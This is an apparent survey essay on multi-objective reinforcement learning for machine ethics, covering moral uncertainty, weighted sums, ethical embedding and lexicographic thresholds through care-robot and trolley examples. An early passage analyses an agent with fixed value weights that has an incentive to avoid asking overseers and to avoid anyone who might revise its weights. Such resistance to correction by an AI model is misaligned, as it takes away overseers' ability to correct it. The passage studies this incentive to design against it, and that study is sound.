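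Their first test is "Cake or Death", a puzzle from an earlier paper by Armstrong. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking people cakes is ethical and that killing them is. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong act scores 0. The agent can also ask a companion which is right, without penalty. Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking before acting 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the best policy is to ask. An agent that could not ask would kill three people, because the expected values are calculated from its absurd 50% credence that killing is ethical.

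*Cake, or death!*, a forum post about the same puzzle, describes an agent that reaches the opposite conclusion because it judges the future by its present mixture of values. It values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, whatever the programmer says. If it asks, it will have to do as it is told, which is worth 1 on average, while killing at once is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. In the two-act case, an agent with fixed weights that has to obey the answer would expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.42. Such an agent has a reason to avoid anyone who might change its weights, which is a serious problem for a designer who expects overseers to revise them.

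Treating the weights as credences removes this incentive only if the agent updates them consistently. The post also describes an agent that can predict the programmer will answer "cake" but changes its credences only when it hears the answer. By not asking, it stays undecided and goes on valuing the deaths at 1.5. To prevent this, the agent must follow the rule of probability that its average credence after any action, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals its current credence. In the two-act case, asking leads to a credence of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.6. Abel and colleagues enforce this rule by making the true utility function a fixed fact about the environment, so the agent cannot make its goal easier by staying ignorant.

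In their second test, "Burning Room", a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person values the object or the robot more. It can take a short route through the fire, take a longer and safer one, or ask first, which lowers its reward by 0.5. Abel and his co-authors conclude that it should ask if there is a fire. At even odds and without discounting, however, the values they list give 5.6 for asking and 5.7 for taking the long route. Those values appear to omit the penalty for an object that burns while the robot takes the long route. With the penalty included, asking is worth 5.35 and the long route 5.2, which supports their conclusion by a small margin.

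The two tests also differ in what the agent asks about. In Burning Room, it asks about the person's own values, and the person is the authority on those, so the answer settles the question. In Cake or Death, it asks what is ethical, and the model assumes that the companion knows. Knoks and Slavkovik see the idea of a true ethical utility function as a strength because it gives words like "right" something to refer to. They object that the agent's policy is sensible only because it maximises expected reward, which in their view has little to do with whether it is moral. The distinction between right and appropriate acts answers part of this objection, because asking first need only be defended as a reasonable response to not knowing what is right.

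### What the losing side leaves behind

Ross writes that people who break a promise to relieve someone else's distress "do not for a moment cease to recognize" the duty to keep it. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of a person who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. The promise is still a reason, though an outweighed one, which helps explain why the person feels the need to apologise after doing the right thing. Ross's duty of reparation concerns past wrongful acts, so it does not obviously cover a promise that someone was right to break.

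If the care robot's weights are importances, insisting on a dose overrides a real claim of the patient's, and the robot may owe them an explanation, or more patience next time. If its weights are credences, it owes the patient nothing if the theory that counts only health is true, and has wronged them if the other theory is true. A robot that doesn't know which theory is true might still apologise as a precaution. Suppose apologising reduces reward by 0.05 but is worth 0.3 if autonomy matters. With a credence of 0.4 that it does, the apology's expected worth is 0.12, so the robot should apologise. If it later becomes certain that only health matters, it should stop apologising, whereas a pluralist robot should continue.

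An apology is therefore weak evidence of pluralism. A utilitarian might also apologise, to keep the patient's goodwill. A designer who wants the robot to make amends needs a reward for doing so and a state that records which claims the robot has overridden.

### Compromises

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway vehicle. In one version, the trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, divert it onto a track where it will hit two people, or push a large man in front of it. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. A deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only the harm the agent causes and treats pushing the man as much worse than diverting the trolley. With five people in the group, the scores are as follows:

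| | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory | Sum at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |

Diverting the trolley has the best weighted sum, although neither theory ranks it first. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that such theories share a scale, so they let the theories vote, with influence in proportion to credence. In one method, each theory spends a limited budget of votes. With this method, the agent followed whichever theory had the higher credence and, apart from minor artefacts, never diverted the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman count this lack of compromise as a flaw. The other method rescales each theory's scores before weighting them, and with it the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly close.

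Whether this is a flaw depends partly on what the rewards stand for. If both stand for real values, diverting the trolley is the best act available, because it does reasonably well on two things that matter. If they stand for rival theories and only one is true, diverting the trolley is certain to be second best, whichever theory that is. It can still be the appropriate choice, just as insurance can be worth buying even though, in hindsight, the buyer would have done better with no policy or a larger one.

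An agent that can find out which theory is correct no longer needs to hedge. Suppose the earlier case also includes a third act, C, which scores 0.7 under both theories. An agent that cannot ask should choose C, whatever the weights mean, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Now suppose the agent can ask, but asking lowers its score by 0.1. If the weights are credences, it should ask and then do A or B, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. If the weights are fixed importances, it should do C without asking.

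### When the entries stand for people

Vamplew and colleagues (2024) connect the option of giving each stakeholder one entry in the reward vector with "jury pluralism", a term they take from Sorensen and colleagues for taking account of users' differing preferences. The weights then determine how much say each stakeholder has. Stakeholders can differ without any of them being mistaken, and the same values need not be at stake for all of them.

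Suppose 60 of the 100 patients on a ward want act A and 40 want act B. If the robot knows these numbers and must choose one act for the whole ward, asking again gains nothing and yields 0.5, as with fixed importances. If it can choose a different act for each patient, asking each one yields 0.9, as with credences, because the robot is uncertain which act that patient wants. A designer who models the ward as a single weighted vote loses the option of treating patients individually.

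Fairness between the entries also makes more sense when they stand for people. Vamplew and his co-authors describe the generalised Gini function, which sorts everyone's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With 0.6 on the lower score and 0.4 on the higher, doing A scores 0.4, because one side gets nothing, while an even split that gives each side 0.5 scores 0.5. A plain weighted sum with 0.6 on the majority ranks A higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. Protecting whoever is worst off is a familiar moral aim, but it is harder to see why anyone should protect the worst-off theory, since a false theory isn't harmed when an agent ignores it.

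People who share the same values can also disagree about how much each one matters. Vamplew's group therefore suggests using rewards to represent the values, giving each person their own function for combining the rewards, and then combining the results across people. In 2024 the group knew of no agent that did all of this.

### Telling what a system assumes

One clue to whether weights represent plural values or uncertainty between theories is whether the agent's observations change them. In the model built by Abel and his co-authors, observations change the credences because these are beliefs about a hidden part of the environment. In a standard multi-objective Markov decision process, the weights belong to the rule that combines the rewards, so a person can change them but the agent's observations do not. A designer can check what triggers the code that updates the weights.

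The name that builders give a system's weights is a less reliable guide to what the rewards stand for. Ecoffet and Lehman call their weights credences, and they distinguish their approach from multi-objective reinforcement learning on the grounds that only one of the ethical rewards may be the true one. But the credences in their experiments are fixed. They also show how to train an agent across many credence settings, so that a designer can change the credences later without retraining it, and they leave an agent that revises its own credences to future research. Without that ability, their agent has no more reason to seek moral evidence than a pluralist agent with known weights.

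The source of the numbers can also help show what they stand for. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer might set the credences from personal belief or from a survey of stakeholders. If 60% of people surveyed favour a theory, using 0.6 as the probability that it is true assumes that popular opinion tracks moral truth to exactly that degree. Without that assumption, the number measures disagreement between people, which remains after the robot has acted.

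Behaviour in a test environment can help show whether an agent treats its rewards as plural values or as rival theories, if the designer varies what the agent can learn. An agent that gives up reward for an answer is uncertain about something, but that could be the true theory, the relative importance of two values, or one patient's wishes. The designer can give the agent a conclusive answer, then offer it a new choice with high stakes for the side the answer went against and low stakes for the other. If the losing side still affects the choice, the agent is treating it as a real value or as a person with a continuing claim. If it has no effect, the agent was treating the two sides as rival theories.

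## Adding up weighted objectives

The agent needs a rule for combining its rewards before it can choose a policy, whether those rewards stand for values, theories or people. Designers usually choose linear scalarization, which takes a weighted sum of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, describes many systems in which designers added an ethical reward to the agent's existing rewards for things like profit or efficiency.

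### Why designers add

The main attraction is that a weighted sum turns a multi-objective problem back into an ordinary one. The weighted sum of expected totals equals the expected total of weighted rewards:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots \mid \pi, \mu\right].$$

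The agent can therefore receive $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ as a single reward at each step, and Dargasz notes that algorithms for single rewards then apply.

A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied to an episode's total rewards or applied at each step and then added up. Other combining rules usually don't. Suppose an agent receives the reward vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a two-step episode, and the rule takes the lower of the two totals. The totals are (1, 1), so the episode scores 1. Applying the rule at each step gives 0 both times, so the agent gets no reward for the episode. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both calculations give 1. A weighted sum also gives the same result whether the designer applies it to the average totals across episodes or applies it to each episode's totals and then averages, while other rules can give different results.

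### What no weights can select

In the care robot example, only P1, which insists on every dose, and P5, which leaves every dose to the patient, lie on the convex hull. Let $w$ be the weight on compliance and $1 - w$ the weight on autonomy.

| Policy | Compliance, autonomy | Weighted score | Score at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0, 0.0 | w | 0.667 |
| P2 | 0.9, 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.78w | 0.640 |
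| P3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.30 + 0.50w | 0.633 |
| P4 | 0.7, 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.25w | 0.617 |
| P5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1 − 0.5w | 0.667 |

No value of $w$ puts P2, P3 or P4 first. P1 and P5 tie when $w$ is two thirds. Below that, P5 scores highest, because its score rises as $w$ falls while the scores of P2, P3 and P4 drop. Above it, P1 scores highest, because its score grows fastest as $w$ rises.

Moving the weight on compliance from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore replaces a robot that never insists with one that always insists. Trying more weights in between doesn't help, because a sweep over weights can recover only points on the hull (*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, 2026).

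A good reply to this criticism of linear scalarization, which critics often leave out, is that randomly mixing P1 and P5 can beat the other three policies. Suppose the robot follows P1 in 40% of courses, chosen at random, and P5 in the other 60%. Its average compliance is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and its average autonomy is 0.6. P4 has the same compliance but an autonomy score of only 0.45. Other mixtures of P1 and P5 score (0.8, 0.4), compared with P3's (0.8, 0.3), and (0.9, 0.2), compared with P2's (0.9, 0.12).

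This also explains why the weights never select P2, P3 or P4. Each of them does worse than some mixture of P1 and P5, and under any weights a mixture scores an average of P1's and P5's scores, so it cannot beat the better of the two. If only long-run averages matter and the robot may randomize, it loses nothing by never using P2, P3 or P4.

The objection to linear scalarization therefore depends on how randomizing affects the people involved. If a warehouse robot alternates between a quick route and a quiet one, people may care only about the average over many nights. With the care robot, 40 patients in every 100 would have every refusal overridden and the other 60 would get no pressure at all, so no patient would receive the average treatment of (0.7, 0.6). A hospital that wants each course to be acceptable by itself, or wants the robot to behave predictably, has a reason to prefer P4 that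 doesn't show up in the averages.

The weights also can't determine the proportions of a mixture. At a weight of two thirds, every mixture of P1 and P5 has the same score, and at any other weight one of the two scores higher than any mixture of them. To get the 40:60 mixture, the designer has to specify it another way, for instance by requiring an average compliance of 0.7 and maximising autonomy subject to that.

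### Making the ethical objective win

All-or-nothing behaviour is useful if one objective should take priority. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) uses it in a method called *ethical embedding*. The method combines an agent's individual objective, such as reaching a destination quickly, with an ethical objective into one summed reward under which every optimal policy is ethical.

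The designer begins with the ethical reward. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value as a set of norms plus a function that grades actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The agent receives −1 for each norm it breaks and a positive reward for praiseworthy acts. Acts that are blameworthy but permitted earn 0. The grades account for *supererogatory* acts, which many philosophers recognise as good but beyond duty, and which a list of norms would miss.

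An *ethical policy* never breaks a norm and collects as much of the reward for praiseworthy acts as any policy can. Among the ethical policies, an *ethical-optimal* one does best on the individual objective. The method has to find a weight for which only ethical-optimal policies maximize the weighted sum of the objectives.

The next step is to compute the convex hull. The group uses Convex Hull Value Iteration, an existing algorithm that works out, for every state, which value vectors some choice of weights could select. The ethical-optimal policy is the one on the hull with the highest ethical total. The designer then compares it with the runner-up, the hull policy with the next highest ethical total. If $V_0$ stands for the individual total and $V_e$ for the ethical total, with a star for the ethical-optimal policy and a prime for the runner-up, the weight must satisfy

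$$w > \frac{V_0' - V_0^*}{V_e^* - V_e'}.$$

The numerator is what the agent gives up by behaving ethically, and the denominator is the ethical improvement it gets in return. An *ethical weight* is any weight large enough to meet this condition.

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance is the care robot's individual objective and autonomy its ethical one. P5 is ethical-optimal, and the only other policy on the hull is P1, so the weight on autonomy must exceed (1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0) = 0.5 for P5 to score highest. Computing the hull first avoids setting the weight too low. P4 has the second-highest autonomy score of the five policies, and comparing P5 with P4 would give a threshold of 0.36. At a weight of 0.4, however, P1 scores 1.0 and P5 only 0.9, so the robot would insist on every dose.

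Finally, the designer trains the agent on the summed reward with an ordinary algorithm. With a weight of 0.6, the care robot earns 0.1 whenever the patient takes a dose and 0.06 whenever the robot accepts the patient's answer. The group looks for the smallest weight that works, to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

### The Public Civility Game

Both papers test the method on the same small grid world. Two agents walk to their destinations, and the one on the left finds garbage blocking its way. It can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The other agent follows a fixed routine, with a 50% chance of standing still at the first step. The learning agent gets 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. In the 2022 version it also gets −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin, while the 2021 version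 uses −10 and 10. Three policies lie on the hull:

| Policy | Individual total | Ethical total, 2022 | Optimal weights, 2022 | Ethical total, 2021 | Optimal weights, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

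The differences look large because the discount factor is only 0.7. Rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 20 come to 4.67 after discounting, so the unethical agent arrives on its fourth step. A total of 0.59 means arriving on the sixth step, so behaving civilly takes two extra steps.

With a weight of 0.71 on the 2021 scale, an agent using Q-learning, a standard single-reward algorithm, settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The 2022 paper's account of training repeats the 2021 scale's figures of 0.71 and 2.4, so it probably adds no independent evidence. The 2021 paper calls the game "far from being realistic". The experiment confirms that the calculation works where the designer can compute everything in advance, which is a much weaker result than success in a hospital or on a road.

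The game also shows how demanding the definition of an ethical policy is. The regimented agent breaks no norm, and a weight of 5.3 would be enough to produce it, but the method rejects it because another policy uses the bin more often. Using the bin was supposed to be praiseworthy without being obligatory, yet under this definition an agent that sometimes skips it is unethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may seem too restrictive but say their guarantee requires it.

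### Why a large enough weight exists

The proof that an ethical weight exists relies on the fact that an environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. For each policy that falls short ethically, the designer can divide its gain on the individual objective over the ethical-optimal policy by its ethical shortfall. For the care robot, these ratios are 0.5 for P1, 0.45 for P2, 0.43 for P3 and 0.36 for P4. Because there are finitely many ratios, one is the largest, and any weight above it makes the ethical-optimal policy score highest. Randomized policies need no separate check, because none can score higher than the best deterministic policy.

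A weighted sum can therefore give the same best policy as a strict ranking that puts the ethical objective first. With a weight above 0.84, it also ranks all five care policies by autonomy score. A designer can keep the objectives separate while deciding what they mean, then combine them into one number for training the agent.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no single Markov reward can reproduce a lexicographic ordering, because their result concerns the ranking of every policy, including those that randomize. Suppose one robot follows P5 in 28% of courses and P4 in the rest, for an average of (0.644, 0.604), and another uses the 40:60 mixture of P1 and P5, for (0.7, 0.6). A strict ranking by autonomy puts the first robot higher, but the sum does so only if the weight exceeds 14. Mixtures with closer autonomy scores need even larger weights, and no weight is large enough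 for all of them. The sum identifies the best policy correctly but can rank flawed ones in the wrong order, which matters when training stops short of the best.

A designer can also wait to add the objectives until the agent picks an action. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes an agent that learns separate estimates of each action's future ordinary reward and future compliance with norms, then adds them with a weight on compliance. The same guarantee holds, and people can still inspect the separate estimates to see why the agent chose an action.

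### What the guarantee assumes

The proof makes a strong assumption, that there is at least one ethical policy, which keeps every norm and also collects the maximum reward for praiseworthy acts. Suppose a rescue robot must not enter a private garden without permission, and two injured people are lying inside. Helping each person earns 1, and entering breaks the norm and earns −1. No policy can both keep the norm and help them, so the guarantee doesn't apply. An agent trained on the sum would go in, because −1 + 2 is more than 0. Many people would approve, but the decision depends on counting one broken norm as much as one good deed, which the designer adopted by giving the two parts equal weight.

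Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude genuine moral dilemmas from their definition of a value. They borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That may be right about perfectly balanced cases, but it doesn't cover the garden example, where most people think one answer is better.

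The method also requires computing the convex hull before training starts, and Convex Hull Value Iteration requires the probability that each action leads to each state. The algorithm has therefore already found the ethical policy before the designer knows the smallest weight. Training is then worthwhile mainly when a separate agent has to learn the behaviour itself, as in the group's scenario, where a designer builds an environment for somebody else's agent. If the environment is too large to compute the hull, the designer has to guess a weight, and the proof guarantees only that some weight would work.

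### Several moral values

With more than one moral value, the designer needs several weights at once. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) combines the earlier approach with linear programming, a technique for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

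An invented example shows why the technique fits. A car has three policies, scored on safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement means reaching the destination. Policy A scores (10, 4, 2), B scores (10, 3, 5) and C scores (9, 9, 9). If safety comes first and comfort second, A should rank first. With a weight of 1 on achievement, A beats B only if the weight on comfort exceeds 3. A beats C only if the weight on safety exceeds 7 plus five times the weight on comfort, so the safety weight must be more than 22. Each competing policy adds one inequality, and each objective tends to need a much larger weight than the one ranked below it.

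The 2026 paper's example is a simulated autonomous vehicle with the same three values, where achievement is the agent's individual objective. The vehicle learned to behave in line with the values, and its behaviour changed with their order. The paper also uses an artificial environment to measure how the amount of computation changes as the number of values increases. The guarantee is relative to an ordering that somebody has to supply, so the method will produce the wrong behaviour if that ordering is wrong.

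Sometimes nobody is willing to rank the objectives. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir moved away from combining objectives into a single sum. They argue that it is hard to define a function that perfectly captures an organisation's preferences between its values, and they assume only that a protocol that does better on every value is better. Their method computes the Pareto front and lets the organisation's decision-makers choose from it.

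The test case was a simulated fire with 400 states. A firefighter faces a moderate fire and four people to rescue, with poor visibility and unready equipment. The two values are professionalism, meaning adherence to the organisation's rules, and proximity, meaning attention to how the incident affects the community. The algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols. A protocol that was best on both values would have dominated all the others, so none was, and there is no ethical policy in the earlier sense. The 2021 guarantee would not cover this fire if both values counted as parts of the ethical objective.

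In the example, the protocol with the most proximity scores 0.74 on that value and 0.48 on professionalism, and it begins by evacuating someone. Under the model's rules, evacuating with poor visibility and unready equipment injures the firefighter. Neither value directly reflects this injury unless the firefighter is incapacitated, so a decision-maker who looks only at the two scores would not know about it.

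### Choosing the weights

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies, so a weight does not measure importance, though designers often read it that way. Someone who thinks compliance somewhat more important than autonomy might choose weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and would get P5, the policy with the lowest compliance. If the hospital then counted compliance in doses, from 0 to 10, the same weights would give P1 a score of 6 and P5 a score of 3.4, and the robot would insist on every dose. The 2021 paper cites a warning by Vamplew's group that the relative scale of the rewards heavily influences what an agent learns under a weighted sum. The two versions of the civility game illustrate this effect, since weights of 0.7 and 7 represent the same preferences.

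The required weight also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the unethical, regimented and ethical policies in the civility game would have individual totals of about 17, 15.5 and 15, and ethical totals of −0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the 2022 scale. A weight of 1.4 would then be enough, instead of 7, even though civility would matter just as much.

The smallest sufficient weight leaves almost no margin. At 7.1, the ethical policy scores 2.29 and the regimented policy 2.28, so an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily settle on the wrong one. A very large weight magnifies errors in the agent's estimates of ethical totals. At a weight of 1,000, an error of 0.01 shifts the score by 10, more than twice the largest difference between the policies' individual totals, so the agent may need a great deal of experience to tell a quick ethical route from a slow one. The published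 training result uses a single weight, so it doesn't show how quickly learning deteriorates as the weight grows.

A weight can also stop working when circumstances change. The care robot's threshold of 0.5 assumes that a patient left alone takes half of the doses. If another patient would take only three in ten, then at a weight of 0.6, P5 scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and P1 still scores 1.0. The robot would therefore not leave every dose to this patient, who refuses more often than the first.

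Some people object to adding the objectives together at all, because doing so puts money or convenience on the same scale as injuries and broken promises. A defender can answer that with a large enough ethical weight, no reward in the environment can outweigh a violation. That holds only while the rewards stay the same. If the reward for arriving in the civility game rises from 20 to 40 and the weight stays at 7.1, the unethical policy scores about 8.0, the regimented one 6.4 and the ethical one 5.7, so the agent does best by ignoring the other agent's safety. A delivery company could have the same effect by doubling its bonus for speed, even if the ethical reward didn't change.

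The designer can recompute the weight each time somebody notices such a change. A person who thinks arriving earlier can never justify hurting a neighbour will prefer a rule that compares the ethical totals first and uses arrival times only to break ties.

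## Ranking objectives and setting thresholds

A *lexicographic ordering* compares policies on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter, then their second. The designer ranks the objectives instead of weighting them, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one injury.

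### From a strict ranking to a threshold

When autonomy is ranked first and compliance second, the care robot follows P5, which leaves every dose to the patient. P5 alone has the highest autonomy score, so compliance does not affect the choice. Because exact ties are rare, lower-ranked objectives usually have no effect under a strict ranking.

In a *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, the designer sets a level τ (tau) above which more of the top objective no longer counts. With two objectives, **V** ranks above **V**′ if

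$$\min(V_1, \tau) > \min(V'_1, \tau), \quad \text{or} \quad \min(V_1, \tau) = \min(V'_1, \tau) \text{ and } V_2 > V'_2.$$

The selection formula that Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues recommended in 2018 ranks an objective such as safety first, with a threshold, and performance second. With more than two objectives, every objective except the last has its own threshold. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced this approach to reinforcement learning in *Multi-criteria reinforcement learning* (1998).

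| Threshold on autonomy | Policies that reach it | Choice | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All five | P1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | P2, P3, P4, P5 | P2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | P3, P4, P5 | P3 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | P4, P5 | P4 | 0.7 |
| 0.46 | P5 | P5 | 0.5 |

No choice of weights could select P2, P3 or P4. Thresholds can select any policy on the Pareto front, because the designer can set each threshold to that policy's score. Any other policy that met all those thresholds and scored higher on the last objective would dominate it, and no policy dominates one on the front.

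A small change in the threshold can abruptly change which policy is chosen. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.46 replaces P4 with P5 and lowers compliance by 0.2, so two members of a hospital committee whose thresholds differ by 0.01 would get very different robots. The jump comes from having only five policies. If the robot could choose between P1 and P5 at random, the same change would lower average compliance only from 0.775 to 0.77.

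Thresholds also create ties that can hide an improvement. At a threshold of 0.4, a new policy with P4's compliance and an autonomy score of 0.6 would tie with P4, even though the new policy dominates P4. The designer can break such ties by comparing the full autonomy scores as a last step.

Some researchers use a *slack* instead of a threshold, which limits how far a policy may fall short of the best available score. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give the example of a journey, where a threshold might require arriving within 30 minutes, while a slack might allow a trip up to 20% longer than the fastest one possible. A slack is useful when the designer doesn't know what scores are possible in the environment.

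### Duties, limits and emergencies

Rankings appeal to people who see some duties as limits on the pursuit of other goals. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits *side constraints*. A delivery robot with a side constraint against hurting people considers only the routes on which it hurts nobody. If there is such a route, a robot that ranks avoiding injuries first makes the same choice. If every option, including staying put, hurts somebody, the side constraint forbids them all, whereas the robot with the ranking picks the one with the fewest injuries.

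A ranking still compares totals, though, so putting honesty first does not stop an agent from telling one lie to prevent several.

A moral disagreement can be expressed as a difference in how objectives are ranked. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the trolley problem in which doing nothing kills five people, diverting the trolley kills three, and pushing a bystander in front of it kills only the bystander. If the norm against personally harming someone ranks above the norm of minimising harm, the agent should divert the trolley. If the ranking is reversed, it should push the bystander.

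The agent's task must also be ranked. In the value systems of Rodriguez-Soto's group, achievement, which represents the task, cannot rank first but can rank above other values. Knoks and Slavkovik object that achievement looks like self-interest, which isn't a moral value, so an agent that ranks it above a moral value will sometimes act immorally by design. Their objection is a reason to put the task last.

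*Threshold deontology* is the view that a duty holds until keeping it would be disastrous. To express this view for a duty of honesty, the designer needs a separate objective for limiting deaths, ranked above honesty, with a threshold at, say, 100 deaths. The agent then refuses to lie as long as honesty leads to no more than 100 deaths. A threshold on honesty itself would not express the view, because it limits how much honesty counts rather than how much harm honesty may cause.

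This arrangement can awkwardly lead the agent to lie to save one person but not to save a hundred. If the threshold allows at most 100 deaths, and honesty leads to 100 deaths that a lie would prevent, both options meet the threshold and the agent tells the truth. If honesty leads to 101 deaths and a lie reduces them to 100, only the lie meets the threshold, so the agent lies. A threshold deontologist could reply that a disaster must be measured by what the lie prevents, but that requires a score for the difference between two options, which an ordinary reward does not provide.

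### Training an agent on a strict ranking

Q-learning, the standard algorithm for a single reward, gives each action in each state a *Q-value*. This is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $s'$ is the state it has reached. This works because the best total from any state equals the next reward plus the discounted best total from the state that follows, a relationship known as the Bellman equation.

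In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) describe an agent with ranked objectives and a separate set of Q-values for each. In each state, the agent first keeps the actions whose value on the top objective is within a small tolerance of the best. Among those, it keeps the actions within the tolerance of the best on the next objective, and so on down the list. When it updates its estimates for one objective, it considers only the actions kept under the higher-ranked objectives.

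An agent can optimize ranked objectives one at a time, keeping only the actions that are best on each objective before moving to the next. This works because a policy that is best on the top objective from every state uses only actions that are best on it. Removing the other actions leaves a smaller, ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the next objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and some technical conditions hold.

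They also require a tolerance above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. A designer can't know that gap in advance. If the tolerance is too large, the eventual loss on the top objective is still at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 1, which may be a lot when the top objective is avoiding injuries.

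Their other method changes the parameters of the policy directly. It first improves the top objective, then maximises the next one while holding the top objective near the level it has reached, $k_1$. With $K_i$ for the score on objective $i$ and ε for a small tolerance, the quantity to maximise is

$$K_2 + \lambda\,(K_1 - k_1 + \varepsilon).$$

The multiplier λ, the weight on the top objective, rises when that objective falls below its permitted level and falls when the objective is above it. The agent is therefore still adding weighted objectives, but the algorithm adjusts the weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

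The group compared these methods with existing safe-learning algorithms in three simulated tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. In the first, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and incurred a cost when the cart left a safe region. The version based on Q-values earned the most reward among the safer algorithms. The second task was a grid with unsafe squares and random movements. The Q-value version was the safest there but earned no reward, while the versions that adjust the policy directly earned the most and were about as safe as most competing algorithms.

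The third task was driving through a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet all of them learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent moves on when it can't improve the top objective. This is a poor outcome for an ethical agent, because a car that has failed to learn to avoid collisions should not go on to learn to reach its destination more often, and ranking the objectives does not by itself prevent that.

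### Why thresholds are harder to train

Researchers have tried to handle thresholds in much the same way. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition that they trace to Gábor and his colleagues. The agent cuts off each Q-value at the threshold,

$$\hat{Q}_i(s, a) = \min(\tau_i, Q_i(s, a)),$$

and treats all the actions that reach the threshold as equally good on that objective.

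The Bellman equation does not hold for this rule, because whether an action is good enough depends on what the agent has already collected. Suppose the care robot needs an autonomy total of 0.4, and a fault forces it to ask on the first four doses. It has then reached 0.4 and could insist on the other six. But its Q-values cover only future rewards, so it insists on two more doses and then asks on the last four to collect another 0.4. Adding past rewards to the state can correct this mistake.

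Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a maze where the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid penalty tiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is worth 10, the threshold is 10 and γ is 0.9. The move into the goal is worth 10, the move before it 9 and the one before that 8.1. Only the final move reaches the threshold, so everywhere else the agent considers only the first objective and takes the shortest route, which crosses the penalty tiles.

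Without discounting, every move is worth 10, because the agent can always reach the goal later. It may wander among the safe tiles forever. A threshold of 5 doesn't help much, since the agent can linger anywhere within a few moves of the goal. Tercan and Prabhu think earlier researchers missed the problem because the second objective in their test was to finish quickly, so the agent went to the goal anyway.

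Constrained optimization, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping other totals within limits, offers a way around this. The two approaches agree whenever the agent can meet all the thresholds together, and the order of the thresholds then makes no difference.

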